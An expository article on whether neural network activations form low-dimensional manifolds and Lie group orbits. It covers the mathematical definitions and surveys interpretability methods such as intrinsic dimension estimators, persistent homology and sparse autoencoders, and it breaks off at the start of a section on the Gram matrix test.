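# Whether the learned feature spaces of neural networks have low-dimensional Lie group structure

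## What it means for a feature space to have Lie group structure

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are called its activations. Researchers treat the activations of a layer with a thousand units as the coordinates of one point in a thousand-dimensional space, called the layer's feature space. When a generator or decoder turns such points back into images, the space is usually called a latent space.

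Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs are good enough, without directly specifying where the activations should lie in feature space. The activations for related inputs still tend to form orderly arrangements. Several lines of research propose that as the input varies in some regular way (an object turns, a face ages, the months go by), its activation moves along a smooth curve or surface of few dimensions, carried by a continuous group of transformations called a Lie group. If this is right, a handful of matrices would describe how thousands of activation values change together. The proposal needs careful definitions, because it can be stated so loosely that every network satisfies it. The rotations of a plane are enough to introduce nearly all of these definitions.

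### Rotations of a plane

Suppose a fixed camera photographs a cup with a handle as the cup rotates on a turntable, and a network takes the photographs as input. For simplicity, suppose also that one of the network's layers has only two units, whose activations are (cos θ, sin θ) when the cup is at angle θ. One full turn then moves the activation point once around a circle of radius 1.

A manifold is a set that looks, close up, like flat space of some fixed dimension. Hall's textbook *An Elementary Introduction to Groups and Representations* defines a subset of n-dimensional space as a k-dimensional manifold if, around each of its points, one can choose smooth coordinates in which the subset is exactly where all but the first k coordinates stay constant. A circle of radius 1 is a one-dimensional manifold because, in polar coordinates, the radius stays at 1 and only the angle varies. A figure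 of eight is not a manifold because no smooth coordinates make it look like a single line at its crossing.

A group is a set of operations that can be composed, where composition is associative, one operation (the identity) changes nothing, and every operation has an inverse (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022, *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*). A group acts on a set when each of its elements moves the points of the set, and applying one element and then another has the same effect as applying their composite. For example, the rotations of a plane about its centre form a group that acts on the plane. Turning by 30° and then by 40° is the same as turning by 70°, and turning by −30° undoes a turn of 30°. These rotations also form a Lie group, which is a group that is also a manifold, with smooth composition and inversion. A single angle specifies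 each rotation, and a turn of 360° is the same as no turn, so the group has the shape of a circle. This circle of rotations is distinct from the circle of points that the activations form.

Rotating the plane by an angle t multiplies each point (x, y), written as a column, by a matrix R(t). The generator A is the derivative of R(t) at t = 0.

```
R(t) = | cos t   −sin t |        A = | 0   −1 |
       | sin t    cos t |            | 1    0 |
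```

Multiplying (x, y) by A gives (−y, x), an arrow at right angles to the line from the centre and as long as the point's distance from it. This is the velocity with which the point sets off. To get from the generator back to the rotations, one chains together many small steps, as Rao and Ruderman do in *Learning Lie Groups for Invariant Visual Perception*. A step of size t/N multiplies a point by roughly I + (t/N)A, where I is the matrix that changes nothing, and N steps multiply it by the Nth power of that. Ten steps towards a quarter turn push the point (1, 0) out to a distance of 1.13 from the centre, because each step runs straight along the tangent. A thousand steps leave it at 1.001. In the limit the product is the matrix exponential:

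exp(tA) = I + tA + t²A²/2! + t³A³/3! + …

Since A² = −I, the even terms of the series for exp(tA) sum to (1 − t²/2! + t⁴/4! − …)I and the odd terms to (t − t³/3! + …)A. These are the series for cosine and sine, so exp(tA) = (cos t)I + (sin t)A, which is R(t). Hall's textbook proves that every continuous family of invertible matrices F(t) with F(0) = I and F(s + t) = F(s)F(t) equals exp(tX) for exactly one generator X, so describing such a family by its generator loses no information.

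The matrix exp(tA) moves the point (1, 0) to (0.87, 0.5) at 30°, to (0, 1) at 90°, to (−1, 0) at 180° and back to (1, 0) at 360°. The orbit of a point is the set of all points the group can move it to. Under the same A, the orbit of (3, 0) is a circle of radius 3, and the orbit of the centre is just the centre itself.

A linear action assigns each group element a matrix, so that composing elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. (Mathematicians call this a "group representation", but that term is best avoided where "representation" also means a network's activations.) The rotations of a plane can also act linearly on larger spaces. In four dimensions, rotation by an angle t might turn one plane by t and a second plane by 2t. An orbit is then usually a closed curve that spans all four dimensions rather than a flat circle, but a single 4 by 4 generator still produces it.

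A map F is invariant if transforming the input leaves its output unchanged, so that F(g·x) = F(x) for every group element g. A map H is equivariant if its output changes by a corresponding transformation, so that H(g·x) = g·H(x). If a network labels every photograph of the cup on the turntable "cup", its output is invariant to the rotation. Its two-unit layer is equivariant, since turning the cup by t multiplies the activations by R(t). Higgins and colleagues show that a stack of equivariant layers followed by an invariant layer is invariant as a whole, because transforming the input only transforms the activations that reach the last layer, which doesn't change that layer's output. An equivariant layer keeps the angle for later tasks that need it, whereas an invariant layer discards it.

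### From visual perception to disentanglement

Hoffman's *The Lie algebra of visual perception* (*Journal of Mathematical Psychology*, 1966) applied Lie algebras (the sets of all generators of Lie groups) to the study of sight. About three decades later, Rao and Ruderman asked whether a program could learn generators from images alone. They gave it pairs of images, one before and one after a small transformation, and modelled the difference between them as xGv plus noise, where v is the first image, G is an unknown generator common to all pairs, and x is the unknown size of the transformation in that pair. The program alternated between estimating x for the current pair and slowly adjusting G. After 50,000 pairs of random 20-pixel images, with the second image in each pair shifted by half a pixel, the learned matrix came close to the one they had derived by hand, up to a scaling factor. Its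 exponential could shift an image by as much as 13.5 pixels, though with some artefacts in images that had fine detail.

The generator learned from tiny steps also predicted large ones, which is a good sign for the method. But the experiment used pixel space, where shifts already act linearly. It shows that the method can recover a generator when one exists, but it doesn't test whether a trained network's own features have one.

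Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, moved the group from pixels to features. Disentanglement is the aim of having a network keep separate aspects of the world, such as position and colour, in separate parts of its feature space, and the field had no agreed definition of it. Theirs starts from a set W of states of the world, a set O of observations such as photographs, and a feature space Z. Some process b turns states into observations, the network h turns observations into activations, and f is the two in succession, from W to Z. A group G acts on the states and splits into independent subgroups, G = G₁ × … × Gₙ. The features are disentangled with respect to that splitting if three conditions hold:

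1. There is an action of G on Z.
2. The map f is equivariant: g·f(w) = f(g·w) for every g in G and every w in W.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁, …, Zₙ such that Gᵢ alone affects Zᵢ, and all the other subgroups leave it fixed.

The features are *linearly* disentangled if the action on Z is also linear. *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) restates the linear version so that each subgroup acts linearly on its own subspace and the group acts directly on the data.

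The group acts on states of the world rather than on images because turning the cup brings new parts of it into view, so no operation on the pixels of one photograph yields the next. Hidden parts can also make condition 2 fail. When the handle is behind the cup, the photographs at 175° and 185° may be identical, and then so are the activations. After a further quarter turn, the handle appears at slightly different places in the two photographs, and the activations differ. No action on Z can reproduce this, because an action sends each point to only one point. Higgins and colleagues accept that this is a problem in theory, but expect that an agent that can move and look again will get round it in practice.

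Their worked example is a small grid world in which one object moves left, right, up and down and changes colour. An object that steps off one edge reappears at the opposite edge, and the colours also form a cycle. With N positions each way and N colours, a linearly disentangled map places the state (x, y, c) at angles of 360x/N, 360y/N and 360c/N degrees on three circles in three separate planes. A step to the right rotates the first plane by 360/N degrees and leaves the other two unchanged. This group is finite, but it is a subgroup of the continuous group of rotations of the three planes.

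Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, on pictures of the grid. It put horizontal position, vertical position and colour on three separate straight axes, so a step to the right added a constant to the activations, whereas the ideal solution rotates them. Adding a constant is not a linear operation, although appending an extra coordinate fixed at 1 makes it linear. A more serious problem is that N steps to the right wrap the object around the grid to its starting position, but N additions leave the activations far from where they began. The features were roughly disentangled in the general sense, but they did not preserve the cyclic structure of the group.

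The definition also rules out disentangling three-dimensional rotation into independent rotations about three axes, which people had hoped to do. These rotations are not independent because their order matters. A quarter turn about one axis followed by a quarter turn about another gives a different result from the same turns in reverse order. A feature space can still separate rotation as a whole from colour. The definition also takes the splitting of G as given. Higgins and colleagues suggested that agents would find useful splittings by acting on the world. A follow-up paper, *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019), argues that such action is necessary.

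### Four claims of rising strength

*What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) classifies accounts of concepts by their mathematics and separates those based on manifolds from those based on groups of transformations. Testing a trained network requires finer distinctions, because evidence for a weak claim is easily mistaken for evidence of a strong one. This section therefore distinguishes four claims.

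The manifold claim is that the activations for a family of inputs lie near a low-dimensional manifold. The orbit claim is that this manifold is also an orbit of a Lie group acting linearly on the feature space. The equivariance claim is that a real transformation of the input corresponds to an operator in that group action, and that the operator is the same for every input. The use claim is that the network's later computation depends on this structure.

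Suppose that the photographs of the turning cup traced an egg-shaped loop in a plane, blunter at one end than at the other. The loop would be a one-dimensional manifold, so the manifold claim would hold. But the orbit claim would fail, because the only closed curves that a linear action of a Lie group can trace in a plane are ellipses, including circles. (Stretching the plane by a matrix C turns a circle into an ellipse and the generator A into CAC⁻¹, which is also a generator.)

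The months of the year illustrate the difference between the orbit claim and the equivariance claim. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves that if word co-occurrence statistics are unchanged under a group, then the learned word vectors are built from the group's elementary linear actions, and it recovers the known circle of months in this way. Twelve points evenly spaced around a circle lie on an orbit of the plane rotations, but no operation on strings of letters turns "March" into "April" and also "April" into "May". One could instead test equivariance by replacing each month with the next in whole sentences and checking whether a single matrix maps the old activations to the new ones in every sentence. The circle alone does not determine whether the activations would pass this test.

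Equivariance can fail even where a real transformation exists. Suppose the cup at angle θ has activations (cos θ, sin θ), and a jug on the same turntable has activations (2 cos θ, −2 sin θ). Each object's activations trace a circle, which is an orbit. But turning the table by 10° moves the cup's point anticlockwise and the jug's point clockwise. No single matrix does both, because a matrix that rotates the circle of radius 1 anticlockwise also rotates the circle of radius 2 anticlockwise.

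A layer can be equivariant without affecting anything downstream. Suppose a layer multiplies the pixels v of an image by an invertible matrix M, and the matrix T shifts images sideways. The activations of the shifted image are MTv, which equals (MTM⁻¹)(Mv). The matrix MTM⁻¹ therefore maps the original activations to the shifted image's activations for every image, even if M is random and untrained. Similarly, a network might encode the angle of the cup in two units to which every later layer gives a weight of zero. Rotating those two activations would not change the output. If instead the layer feeds a decoder, and rotating the two activations by 30° turns the decoded cup by 30° from any starting angle, then all four claims hold.

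The claims are ordered by strength only if each one includes those before it. A network could compute with a circle of months or weekdays even if no transformation of the input corresponds to rotating the circle. An experiment that established this would support the claim that the network uses an orbit, but would have no bearing on whether the network is equivariant.

### Why the weakest reading is empty

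The orbit claim above requires a *linear* action. Without linearity, the claim would be only that the activations move along an orbit of some Lie group, which excludes almost nothing for a one-parameter family of inputs.

If a smooth curve in feature space has finite length, never stops and never crosses itself, its velocities can be extended to a vector field, which assigns an arrow to every point of the space. Each point near the curve gets the curve's velocity at the closest point, and the velocities fade smoothly to zero a short distance away. (If the curve has ends, it is first extended a little beyond them.) In *Partitions of Unity and Vector Fields*, Allais and Joseph set as an exercise the general fact that a smooth vector field on a compact manifold inside n-dimensional space extends to a smooth field on the whole space.

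The flow of the field is the family of maps Φₜ, where Φₜ takes each point of the space to where it ends up after following the arrows for time t. Following the arrows for time s and then for time t is the same as following them for time s + t, so Φₜ∘Φₛ = Φₛ₊ₜ, and Φ₋ₜ undoes Φₜ. The lecture notes *Vector fields* describe the flow of a complete field as a homomorphism from the real numbers to the smooth invertible maps of the space. The flow is therefore an action of the real numbers under addition, which form a one-dimensional Lie group. The original curve is part of one orbit of this action, or a whole orbit if the curve is closed.

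A vector field is complete if a point can follow it for any length of time. Not every field is complete. For example, on a line where the speed at position x is x², a point that starts at ½ is at 1/(2 − t) after time t, so it goes off to infinity by t = 2. This can't happen with a field that vanishes outside a bounded region, so the field just constructed is complete. The condition that the curve not cross itself is necessary because the field would need two different vectors at a crossing, but curves in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly ever cross themselves by accident.

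In this sense, the egg-shaped loop is an orbit after all, and so is any scribble. A path in a face generator's latent space along which the decoded face grows older is also part of an orbit, and would be even if the generator had learned nothing regular about ageing. Requiring a whole closed surface to be an orbit does restrict its shape. For instance, a closed surface with two holes is not an orbit of any Lie group. The requirement does not restrict the shape of a small patch, because one can always slide the patch along its own coordinate lines.

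Equivariance is just as easy to obtain when the action need not be linear. Higgins and colleagues point out that if f is a one-to-one correspondence between states and feature points, the action on Z can be defined as g·z = f(g·f⁻¹(z)). To apply g to a feature point, one finds the state that produced it, transforms that state, and computes the new activations. If f sends different states to different points but does not reach all of Z, the same definition works on the points it does reach. Any network that gives different states different activations is therefore equivariant to every group that acts on those states, though the action on the features may be very complicated. The restrictive requirements in their definition are therefore the separation into independent parts and, above all, linearity.

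### What gives the claim content

The most common restriction is that the action be linear. A single matrix A then determines the curve exp(tA)x from any starting point x, whereas an arbitrary flow could bend differently at every place. This restriction excludes little when there are few points in a large space, because the points will usually be linearly independent. For example, if twelve month vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are linearly independent, some matrix maps each month to the next regardless of how the vectors are arranged, so they cannot rule out a linear operator.

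Requiring the action to preserve distances is much stricter. Hall's textbook shows that exp(tA) is a rotation for every t exactly when A is antisymmetric, meaning that flipping A across its diagonal changes the sign of every entry, as it does for the generator of plane rotations. The distance between exp(sA)x and exp(tA)x then depends only on t − s. For the months, this means that pairs separated by the same number of months must be equally far apart, so January must lie as far from February as June does from July. This condition can fail with twelve points or with four. A test for it also rejects ellipses, which are orbits of linear actions, so a negative result is evidence only against the claim that the action preserves distances.

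The claim of Lie group structure also gains content from the requirement that one operator work for all starting points. A matrix fitted to the cup's loop describes only that loop, unless the same matrix also correctly moves the activations of jugs and lamps when they turn, in which case it describes turning in general. Rao and Ruderman built this requirement into their model by letting the amount x vary from pair to pair while holding G fixed. The cup and the jug with opposite directions failed the requirement, though each looked faultless alone.

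The researcher has to define the parameter t by something outside the feature space, such as an angle, a number of years or a number of months, before looking at the activations. Suppose that the cup's activations sit on the circle at the angle θ + ½ sin θ instead of θ. They still cover the whole circle once, and rotations still map the circle to itself, so the orbit claim holds. But turning the table by 10° now moves the point by about 15° when the cup is near θ = 0° and by about 5° when it is near 180°, so degrees of the turntable do not add up the way a group parameter must. A researcher who was free to relabel the positions afterwards could always stretch or compress the scale until they did. If t is fixed in advance, R(s + t) = R(s)R(t) becomes a prediction that applying the operator for 20° twice has the same effect as applying the operator for 40° once.

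A set of several generators must also be closed under the Lie bracket, [A, B] = AB − BA, which measures how much the order of two operations matters. Suppose we take a small step of size ε along A, then along B, then back along A, then back along B. The four steps cancel if A and B commute. Otherwise, a displacement of about ε² times the bracket remains. A group contains all composites of its elements, so this displacement must also belong to the group. The bracket of any two generators must therefore be a weighted sum of generators already in the set. A single generator always meets this condition because [A, A] = 0.

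The generators of rotating a picture in its plane and shifting it to the right do not close, because their bracket generates a vertical shift. Adding the generator of the vertical shift closes the set, and the three generators together give the three-dimensional group of rigid motions of the plane. The generators of rotation about the three axes of space also close, since the bracket of any two is, up to sign, the third. Matrices fitted to noise usually do not close with so few generators. Repeatedly bracketing two arbitrary d by d matrices almost always produces new directions until there are d² of them, or ten thousand for a hundred-dimensional feature space. A researcher who has fitted one matrix to rotation and others to shifts can compute the brackets and check whether they stay within the span of the fitted matrices. The number of independent generators at which the process stops is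 the dimension of the group, and it has to be small for "low-dimensional" to describe the group as well as the manifold.

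## Testing whether activations lie on a low-dimensional manifold

The manifold claim is about a family of inputs, so a test begins by choosing one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) chose nine families for the open language model Llama-3.1-8B. For most families, they wrote a sentence with a blank and filled it in different ways. "They are {age} years old." gave 99 inputs, and a sentence about the temperature outside gave 150. They recorded the activations at layer 19, where each activation is a point with 4,096 coordinates.

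Researchers must choose a token position as well as a layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes separate activations for each one. Bhalla and colleagues used the last token, whose activations can carry information about everything before it. In the age sentences, the last token is always the full stop, so any difference between the activations must come from the earlier words. Vision models that divide an image into patches require the same choice. Researchers should make these choices in advance, because picking the best-looking of thirty layers amounts to running thirty tests and reporting one.

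Bhalla and colleagues then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In plots of the top few directions, ages and temperatures lay along lines, days of the week on a circle, and years on a helix. But a three-dimensional plot can leave out much of the variation in a 4,096-dimensional space, and they concede in a footnote that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope".

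### Local principal component analysis

PCA on all the points at once measures the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold. The circle traced by the turning cup is one-dimensional, but PCA finds two directions with equal variance. Local PCA does the same calculation on one point and its nearest neighbours. A short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight, so one direction should account for nearly all the variance. If the neighbours extend 0.2 radians (about 11°) to either side, the direction along the circle accounts for 99.7% of the variance.

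The number of important directions at a point is the local dimension. These directions span the tangent space, the flat space that best approximates the manifold near that point. Repeating the calculation at every point also tests for smoothness, because on a smooth, connected manifold the dimension stays the same and the tangent space turns gradually. A sudden change in either suggests a corner, a crossing or a gap.

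The result depends on the size of the neighbourhood. If it covers half the circle, curvature reduces the main direction's share of the variance to 84%, and a rule that counts directions until they reach 95% of the variance gives two dimensions. Noise has a larger effect in small neighbourhoods. Suppose the circle lies in a 50-dimensional space, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in every coordinate. Within 0.2 radians of a point, the direction along the circle holds only 11% of the variance and the 95% rule gives nearly fifty dimensions, even though that direction has six times the variance of any other.

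### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, used only each point's two nearest neighbours, the smallest neighbourhood that works. For each point they computed the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to the second nearest.

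The distribution of μ depends on the dimension d because the volume of a ball grows as the dth power of its radius. If the points are about equally dense out to the second neighbour, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it is within r₂/m of the centre, so that μ is greater than m, is therefore m⁻ᵈ. With F(μ) as the fraction of ratios no larger than μ,

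F(μ) = 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, so d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ.

The formula does not depend on the density. In practice, one sorts the N ratios, sets F to i/N for the ith smallest, plots −log(1 − F) against log μ, and takes the slope of the best-fitting line through the origin as d. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that uses only the median ratio, where F = ½ and so d = log 2 / log μ. If seven points have the ratios 1.08, 1.15, 1.22, 1.40, 1.60, 1.90 and 3.10, the median is 1.40 and d is 0.693/0.336, or about 2.1, which suggests a surface. The median ratio would be 2 for a curve, but 1.07 for ten dimensions and 1.007 for a hundred, so at high dimensions tiny errors in the distances change the estimate a lot.

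With 2,500 points, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. For a 20-dimensional dataset with many outliers, they estimated 6.05. Discarding the largest tenth of the ratios raised this estimate to 22.16, and they adopted that step as standard practice.

Noise is harder to deal with because it distorts the estimate more as data are added. Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave a dimension of 2. In larger samples, the nearest neighbours were so close together that noise dominated the distances, and the estimate rose. They therefore recommend computing the estimate on subsamples of many sizes and looking for a plateau. For 598 images of a face under varying pose and lighting, the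 plateau was at 3.5, compared with an accepted value of 3. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) uses more distant neighbours to similarly show how the estimate changes with scale, which also makes the estimate more robust to noise.

Small families may not have a plateau. Seven weekday vectors are too few for any estimate. Writing hundreds of sentences about each day doesn't necessarily help, because the nearest neighbours of a Monday sentence are likely to be other Monday sentences, and the estimator then measures how Monday sentences differ from each other. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found that weekday activations group this way, in seven clusters with nothing in the arcs between them.

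### Dimension depends on scale

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes how multiplying one coordinate of a manifold by a large factor reduces its measured dimension to one. If a square containing a thousand points is stretched into a strip 10,000 times as long as it is wide, the points are typically about ten widths apart, so their nearest neighbours lie almost exactly along the strip. The strip is still two-dimensional, but the sample is too sparse to detect the second dimension.

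Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, make a more general objection. Nearly all standard layers are Lipschitz maps, which never increase the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor. They prove that such a map cannot raise the dimension of a distribution. Yet published estimates, and their own for three language models on 10,000 passages of text, rise through the early layers. They conclude that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. The estimates instead resemble a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the directions of the space. The common estimators also underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows.

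The theorem is about the limit of infinitely small distances, where a language model's activations have dimension zero because a finite set of tokens produces only isolated points. The plateau method estimates how many directions matter at a chosen scale, and a layer can change that number by magnifying differences that were too small to matter. An estimate of 2 at a stated scale is therefore still informative about a family of inputs, but a rise from 20 to 60 between two layers isn't good evidence that the manifold gained dimensions.

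A single estimate can also mislead when the points lie on manifolds of different dimensions. If half the points lie on curves and half in ten-dimensional clouds, the median shortcut gives about 3.8, which is the dimension of neither. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence that images of different classes lie on separate manifolds whose dimensions may differ, so dimension should be estimated separately for each class or each point.

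### Loops and holes

Persistent homology can distinguish an arc from a circle, which an estimate of dimension cannot do because both are one-dimensional. *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods* (Damrich, Berens and Kobak, 2023) describes the usual version, which joins two points when their distance is below some scale and fills in a triangle when all three of its sides are present. As the scale grows, separate pieces merge, and loops and hollow spaces appear and later fill up. The difference between the scales at which a hole appears and disappears is its persistence, and holes with high persistence are likely to be real.

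If twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring months are 0.52 apart, so the loop appears at a scale of 0.52. It disappears at 1.73, when months a third of the circle apart can be joined into triangles across the middle. Twelve months along a straight line would produce no loop, and a figure of eight would produce two. If the points form a few tight clusters around a ring, the loop appears only once the scale is large enough to bridge the gaps, so a late appearance suggests that the ring is mostly empty. An egg-shaped loop gives much the same result as a circle, so this method can support the claim that the points lie on a manifold, but not the claim that they lie on a group orbit.

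*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) uses persistent homology to count separate pieces and loops in language model activations. High-dimensional noise is a serious obstacle in this setting. Damrich and colleagues placed a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions and added noise of standard deviation 0.25 to each coordinate. With this noise, two copies of the same point are typically 2.5 apart, and points on opposite sides of the circle are only about 3.2 apart. With ordinary distances, persistent homology could not distinguish the true loop from spurious ones.

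They fixed this by connecting each point to its nearest neighbours and measuring distance by how a random walker moves through the resulting network, which recovered the loop. Measuring distance by shortest paths through the same network worked less well, probably because one stray link across the circle can destroy the loop, whereas a random walk averages over many routes.

### A statistical test on whole vocabularies

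The methods so far estimate the properties of a manifold without testing whether one exists. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) developed a hypothesis test for this and applied it to token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer.

For each token, they counted how many other tokens lay within a distance r as r increased. On a d-dimensional manifold, the count grows roughly as rᵈ, so a log-log plot of the count against r is a straight line with slope d. Their null hypothesis was that the token's neighbourhood is a manifold that doesn't curve too tightly. They rejected it if the slope changed at a significance level of 0.001. A second, weaker null hypothesis allowed a "fibre bundle", in which the slope may decrease with distance, just as a narrow strip looks two-dimensional up close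 and one-dimensional from afar. They rejected this hypothesis if the slope increased.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Fibre bundle rejections | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

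About one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, which is roughly what chance would produce if the threshold applied to each token separately, so the number of rejections is weak evidence on its own against the manifold hypothesis. The smallest p-value for each model is better evidence. Robinson and colleagues report that these range from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ after accounting for multiple testing.

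They also argue that the local dimension varies widely within every vocabulary except Llemma7B's at small radii. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but in Mistral7B a quarter of the tokens have a small-radius dimension of 9 or less and another quarter have 220 or more. The variation is more credible than the values themselves. As Facco and colleagues note, methods that count points in balls need exponentially more points as the dimension grows, and no vocabulary is large enough to establish a dimension of 220.

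A rejection at a token also doesn't show whether the neighbourhood has a sharp point, changes dimension, or is a manifold that curves more tightly than the test allows. Robinson and colleagues suspect that words with several meanings are partly responsible for the rejections, since the rejected tokens include "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb.

These results don't rule out a manifold for a small family of concepts. The embeddings of the months could form a perfect circle, and the vocabulary as a whole could still fail the test because it contains thousands of unrelated tokens. The test also used only embeddings, which come before the model has combined any words, while Bhalla and colleagues studied sentences in a middle layer. Running the test on the months alone wouldn't work, because twelve points are too few to fit a slope or detect a change in one.

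### Finding manifolds with sparse autoencoders

So far, researchers have had to guess which inputs belong together, which favours shapes they already know to look for. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* warns of a streetlight effect, noting that the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found is easy to see because it fits in a plane, and that earlier work on modular addition had primed researchers to look for circles.

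Sparse autoencoders let researchers search without first choosing a family. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to approximate each activation x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary D. It computes coefficients z = ReLU(xW), where W is a learned matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and reconstructs the activation as zD. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most coefficients at zero. Researchers usually call the directions "features" and hope each represents one concept.

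An autoencoder needs more than one direction to reconstruct a curved manifold. For example, three directions 120° apart in the plane of a circle centred on zero can reconstruct every point on the circle, even though coefficients can't be negative. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture, because a small fixed group of directions covers the whole manifold. The autoencoder could instead use a separate direction for each short stretch of the circle, which they call shattering. Dilution is between the two, with many overlapping directions and no small group that covers the manifold.

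They produced all three in artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Capture was best when about four directions were active at a time. Fewer led to shattering and more to dilution. They also trained five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B activations from 500 million tokens and found dilution. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more directions than the flat space containing it has dimensions. For calendar years, some directions responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. In a temperature example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, one direction responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Examining either alone would not reveal that they respond to opposite ends of one curve.

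To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded which directions were active for each input, writing sᵢ = 1 if direction i was active and −1 if not. They then fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ), with the first sum over pairs i < j.

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each direction is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two directions after controlling for the others. J is positive for directions that jointly span a manifold, since they tend to be active together, and negative for directions that cover different stretches of it, since they exclude each other. Both cases indicate a shared manifold, so the method groups directions with strong links, whether positive or negative. Comparing the angles between directions, as earlier work did, failed to separate the groups for colours, days and temperature,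 because directions that cover adjacent stretches needn't point the same way.

Without being given any concepts, the procedure recovered manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. These groups are best treated as candidates until the activations they reconstruct pass the tests of dimension and smoothness, because a clustering method can group directions that merely tend to occur in the same texts. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround.

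*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun), a later Goodfire paper, builds the grouping into training by using autoencoders that switch whole blocks of directions on or off together. In the vision model DINOv3, each block had 16 directions available but rarely used more than about four, as measured by stable rank, an effective count of the directions that carry the variance. The average across 32,000 blocks was between two and four. Stable rank describes the flat space around each concept, which can have more dimensions than the manifold itself. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but has a stable rank of two. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, a single block contained the orientation of curves, which earlier studies had found scattered over many neurons. Some of the block's components went through one cycle as a curve turned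 by 360°, and others went through two or more. A linear action that turns one plane by t and another by 2t would produce the same pattern.

### Directions that change from point to point

The tangent directions of a curved manifold change from point to point. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher et al., 2026) measures how much they change in language models. Its method starts from the fact that an activation on a ray from the origin is parallel to the ray's tangent, while an activation on a circle centred on the origin is perpendicular to the circle's tangent. Splitting an activation into parts within and perpendicular to its tangent space therefore roughly separates straight components from curved ones. The split depends on where the origin is, and an activation on a curve of another shape can have both parts.

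They estimated tangent spaces in two ways. They ran local PCA on neighbouring activations, and they also took directions from neighbouring token embeddings and used the network's derivatives to carry them forward to the layer being studied. To check both methods, they trained a small network on two tasks at once. It added numbers modulo 53 using two circles, and it reproduced a list of eight numbers, mostly zeros, which it stored along straight directions. Keeping only the tangent part of the activations preserved the list and reduced addition to chance, while keeping only the perpendicular part did the opposite. The carried-forward directions separated the two tasks almost perfectly. Local PCA was noisier because some of the nearest neighbours belonged to other pieces of the space, the same problem that a union of manifolds causes for estimates of dimension.

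In three language models, they tested which part held information that could be read out as words. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the tangent part alone did better than the full activation on five of six task sets and equally well on the sixth. The other two models differed on arithmetic, where the perpendicular part did better than the full activation in OLMo-2 7B and either part alone did worse in LLaMA-3.2 3B. Most of the readable content thus seems to be in straight directions, with curvature mattering for some tasks in some models.

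They also examined the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in one layer's activations alters the final layer. They restricted it to the tangent space at each point and averaged it over many points. The ratio of the average's size to that of the individual matrices, which they call coherence, is high when the matrices agree and near zero when they cancel. Coherence fell substantially with depth relative to that of the unrestricted Jacobian, especially in Qwen and LLaMA. In later layers, the effects of moving along the manifold therefore differ so much from point to point that no single average matrix describes them well.

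The arrows can have low coherence even when the activations lie on a group orbit. On the cup's circle, the arrow that advances the angle points up at 0° and down at 180°, and the arrows average to zero over a full turn. A single generator A still produces all of them, because the arrow at x is Ax. Many irregular curves would give the same average, so detecting a generator requires comparing each arrow with the point it starts from.

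## Testing whether the points form the orbit of a group

A smooth, low-dimensional set of activations is an orbit only if a single group of matrices maps one point to all the others. If the matrices preserve distances, a researcher can check this without fitting a generator by using the Gram matrix, the table of inner products between all pairs of points.

### The Gram matrix test

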